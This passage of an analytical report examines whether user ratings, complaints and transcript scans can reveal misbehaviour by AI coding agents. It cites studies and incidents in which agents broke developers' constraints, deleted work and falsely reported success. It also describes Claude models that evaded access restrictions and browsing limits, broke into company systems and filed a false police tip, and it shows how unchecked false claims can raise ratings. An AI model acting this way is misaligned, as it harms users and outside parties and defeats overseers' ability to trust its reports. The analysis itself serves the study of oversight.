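Agents' violations of developers' instructions range from trivial to serious. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop, and others made unauthorised changes to cloud infrastructure that put users' data at risk. Either could lead to a two-star rating, so you can't tell from the rating alone how serious the violation was.

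About 90 percent of the episodes only wasted developers' effort or reduced their trust, and another 8 percent did damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven did damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, the agent rewrote a project's history and deleted uncommitted work. The count of eleven is rough because GPT-5.4 did worst at labelling severity, agreeing with the experts in only 64 of 100 cases.

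Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell, but broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards correct code and finished tasks, while honesty about the work and respect for a developer's rules are harder to measure. The evidence is better for broken constraints, whose share grew significantly in both code editors and command-line tools. The growth in inaccurate self-reports isn't significant in either setting alone, and some of it may come from the wider use of command-line agents. Inaccurate self-reports make up 27 percent of episodes with those agents, compared with 20 percent in editors.

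Broken constraints can also make up a larger share of episodes while becoming less frequent. If they had gone from 30 to 45 percent of episodes while episodes per message halved, developers would have encountered a quarter fewer of them per message.

All these figures count only what developers noticed and mentioned, so they leave out edits that a developer quietly undid or never found out about. Tang and colleagues note that developers tend to complain about a broken rule but may silently fix a small coding error themselves, so the table probably overstates how common broken rules are relative to bugs.

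The fall in objections over time is ambiguous for the same reason. Agents may have improved, or developers may have looked less closely. In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code rose from under 20 percent in February 2026 to over 50 percent in recent months. Most of that rise came after Tang and colleagues' data ended, but if the same trend began earlier, part of the fall could be due to developers checking less of the agent's work.

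The study also found that in 91 percent of the episodes with a visible fix, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. The study would usually not count a mistake that the agent fixed before the developer commented on it, so this figure isn't good evidence that agents rarely correct themselves.

### How a false report can raise a rating

Most of the inaccurate self-reports in this study are claims of success that the developer soon disproved, often in the next message. In more than a quarter of them, the agent had also broken a constraint, for instance by reporting that it had met a condition when the required file didn't exist. The study can't include false claims that nobody checked, which are the ones that can raise a rating.

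Take again the agent that can't get a test to pass and earns 3 stars for admitting it. If it claims success instead, suppose that users who check the claim give it 1 star, and users who don't check give it 5. Let v be the share of users who check before rating. The average rating for the false claim is then

5 · (1 − v) + 1 · v = 5 − 4v

which is higher than 3 whenever fewer than half of users check. If a quarter of them do, the false claim earns 4 stars on average, a full star more than the honest report.

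Asking for a rating as soon as the agent stops, as OpenHands does, therefore favours false claims, because few users will have run the code by then. A company could lower the reward for false claims by running the tests itself and showing users the result above the star rating. This would bring v close to 1 for any claim that a test can settle.

### One violation in a thousand sessions

Serious violations are rare, which makes them hard to find through ratings even when users notice them. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong in 1,000 out of a million sessions, such as deleting files the user had told it to leave alone, and users notice 300 of these violations. Three hundred is the right order of magnitude for damage that is hard to reverse, since Tang and colleagues' eleven episodes, all of them noticed, would amount to about 530 per million sessions.

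If users rate 5 percent of sessions, the company has 50,000 ratings, of which perhaps 5,000 are low. Users rate about 15 of the 300 sessions in which they noticed a violation, and we can assume all 15 ratings are low. They also rate about 35 of the 700 sessions with a violation they didn't notice. If one in ten of those ratings is low for an unrelated reason, that adds three or four more low ratings. The 5,000 low-rated sessions therefore contain about 18 of the 1,000 violations.

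| What reviewers read | Transcripts | Violations found | Transcripts per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample of all sessions | 5,000 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Every low-rated session | 5,000 | About 18 | About 270 |

Reading the low-rated sessions finds nearly four times as many violations as reading a random sample for the same work, but it misses 98 percent of all violations. The company also can't estimate the total from the low-rated sessions, because it doesn't know what share of violations lead to low ratings. It can estimate the total from the random sample, where five violations in 5,000 transcripts suggest about 1,000 in a million sessions, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 320 to 2,330. At that rate, a sample of only 1,000 transcripts would have a 37 percent chance of containing no violations.

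Users who notice a violation may be more likely to answer than other users. Let n be the share of violations that users notice, a₁ the response rate of those who notice, a₀ the response rate of everybody else, and b the usual share of low ratings. The share of violations that end up among the low-rated sessions is

n · a₁ + (1 − n) · a₀ · b

With the numbers above, this is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.1, or just under 2 percent. It would be about 6 percent if users who noticed a violation answered four times as often as others. Even if all the users who noticed answered, it would be only about 30 percent, because nobody can complain about the other 70 percent of violations.

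The company may not be able to read all of these transcripts either. If only a fifth of the users who give low ratings agree to share their sessions, reviewers get 1,000 transcripts with about four violations in total.

### Harm to people outside the session

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models on other organisations' websites and servers. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their own browsing tool. Some cases involved US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

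Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, while helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, obtained an access token through a state agency's public dashboard and ran database queries for which the agency normally charges. A user who knew only that the data had arrived would have had good reason to give five stars, and the agency had no way to rate the session.

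Anthropic describes most of these cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Ratings are a particularly poor defence against this, because the alternative is often for Claude to say that it can't do the task, which users tend not to like. This is an inference about how users would rate such sessions, since the cases come from evaluations and internal use rather than customers' rated sessions.

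In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. No user was waiting for the result. The website marked the tip as spam, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it.

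Outsiders often can't complain because they don't know anything has happened. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the companies hadn't noticed. Anthropic didn't notice at first either. According to a letter to the company published by Rep. Casar's office, the earliest break-in happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

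The transcripts did contain the evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the three break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan had missing data too, because it left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, including a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

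A similar scan would do far better than ratings in the example of a million sessions. If it caught 80 percent of the violations and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other sessions, it would flag about 10,800 sessions, 800 of them with a violation. Reviewers would find a violation in one of every 13 or 14 flagged transcripts. But Anthropic was scanning its own tests and training runs, and a company can't search its customers' private code as freely. A scan can also miss kinds of violations that its designers didn't think to look for.

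### Low ratings as a reading list

Users can object to behaviour that no one has built a detector for, so low ratings are useful for choosing which transcripts to read. A company that has time to read 5,000 transcripts could take half from low-rated sessions and half at random. In the example, it would find about nine violations in the first half and two or three in the second. That is fewer than the 18 it would find by reading only low-rated sessions, but it could use the random half to estimate roughly how common violations are. Because the company itself chooses the transcripts, it can weight the two halves correctly.

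Written complaints can be more useful than star ratings for finding misaligned behaviour because they describe what the agent did. Many sessions without a rating also contain them. If half of the users who noticed a violation objected in a message, 150 sessions would contain an objection, ten times as many as have a rating.

Developers object often. Tang and colleagues found an episode in 52 percent of sessions when the previous session in the same repository had one, and in 34 percent when it did not. If the overall share is steady, these figures imply that about two in five sessions contain an episode. A search for any complaint would therefore return some 400,000 of the million sessions, and reading those would be hardly more productive than reading at random. Reviewers would have to search for particular complaints, such as those about deleted work or an ignored prohibition. If that search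 returned 5,000 sessions and 100 of them contained a violation, reviewers would find one in every 50 transcripts.

Because neighbouring sessions are linked, reviewers who find a violation in a low-rated session should also read the sessions before and after it in the same repository, whether or not anyone rated them.

### Ratings as an alarm

Ratings can also show that something has suddenly changed, as long as the change affects enough users. Suppose the million sessions take place over 25 days, so the company receives 2,000 ratings a day, of which 10 percent are low. By chance alone, the number of low ratings varies around 200 with a standard deviation of

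√(2,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 13

If the company sets an alarm at 240 low ratings in a day, three standard deviations above normal, it should get a false alarm about once every two years. Real ratings vary more than this calculation assumes, for example between weekdays and weekends, so false alarms would be more frequent. Suppose an update breaks something in 5 percent of sessions, and half of the affected users who answer give a low rating. The share of low ratings then rises from 10 to 12 percent, or 240 a day, so the alarm sounds on about half of the days.

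The rare violations from the earlier example add about one low rating every two days. If they became ten times as common, the daily number of low ratings would rise by about five, which is well within the normal variation.

Grouping the ratings by recorded facts about each session makes the alarm more sensitive. If the update affects only sessions that users resume after a long break, the company would see 50 low ratings among the 100 from such sessions, instead of the expected 10. But it has to know which groups to compare, because if it watches 500 groups of that size every day, it should expect a false alarm at least every other day.

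### User reports about Codex and Claude Code

Two investigations of declining quality tested whether users could alert a company to problems that its own measurements had missed, although the investigations concerned software faults more than misaligned behaviour.

In autumn 2025, a growing number of users said publicly that Codex had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's investigation. Neither the team's own use of Codex nor its main product metrics had shown an obvious problem. The team expanded the `/feedback` command so that users could rate a result good or bad and explain why, and engineers could trace the conversation to the hardware that had served it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

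The investigation found several smaller faults rather than a single large one. Codex summarises long conversations to save space, and tests confirmed users' suspicion that repeated summaries made it less accurate. Some users had also seen Codex switch languages mid-sentence, and the team traced this to a bug affecting fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. Such a rare bug would hardly have changed the average rating, but the failure was odd enough that the team could identify it from a description.

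Other reports suggested the wrong cause. Users complained that Codex took much longer to finish tasks, while OpenAI's measurements showed that response delays had fallen over time. In a few of the reported sessions, tasks were slow because the model kept retrying them with longer and longer time limits, which faster servers wouldn't have fixed.

The investigation also seems to have missed a fault. Fitch, a Codex user, writes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that a version released on 1 October 2025 changed the settings passed to programs that the agent ran. The programs then fell back on other behaviour without showing an obvious error, and Fitch argues that this kind of fault produces vague reports that the tool feels slow. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with benchmarks and steps to reproduce it, and says it was fixed the next day, more than three months after the release.

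Claude Code had a similar episode in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Clearing old reasoning from resumed sessions | 26 March to 10 April | A bug made the agent forgetful and repetitive |
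| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code; one test showed a 3 percent drop |

Anthropic started investigating complaints in early March but couldn't at first distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. The company's own tests didn't initially reproduce the problems.

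User feedback had also helped cause one of them. Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort after users complained that Claude Code thought for so long that it seemed frozen. Those complaints were accurate, but they came from users who had noticed the delay, and users rarely write in to say that an answer was good because the model thought for longer. After the change, Anthropic added notices explaining how to restore the higher setting, but most users kept the default. A company that read this behaviour as satisfaction would have left the change in place. Further complaints led Anthropic to reverse it.

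Complaints can also arrive late. Nolan (2026) reported on them in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on 14 April, after Anthropic had fixed the first two problems and before it introduced the third. Anyone looking for the cause among that week's changes would have found nothing.

The same complaint can have unrelated causes, too. Claude Code users said their usage limits were running out too fast, and Anthropic believes the cause was the bug that cleared old reasoning, which forced the system to process the same text again. When Codex users made the same complaint, OpenAI traced some reports to fraud-prevention software that had wrongly restricted accounts.

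Anthropic says that people who used `/feedback` or posted specific, reproducible examples allowed it to find and fix the problems. Neither company mentions star ratings in its account of its investigation.
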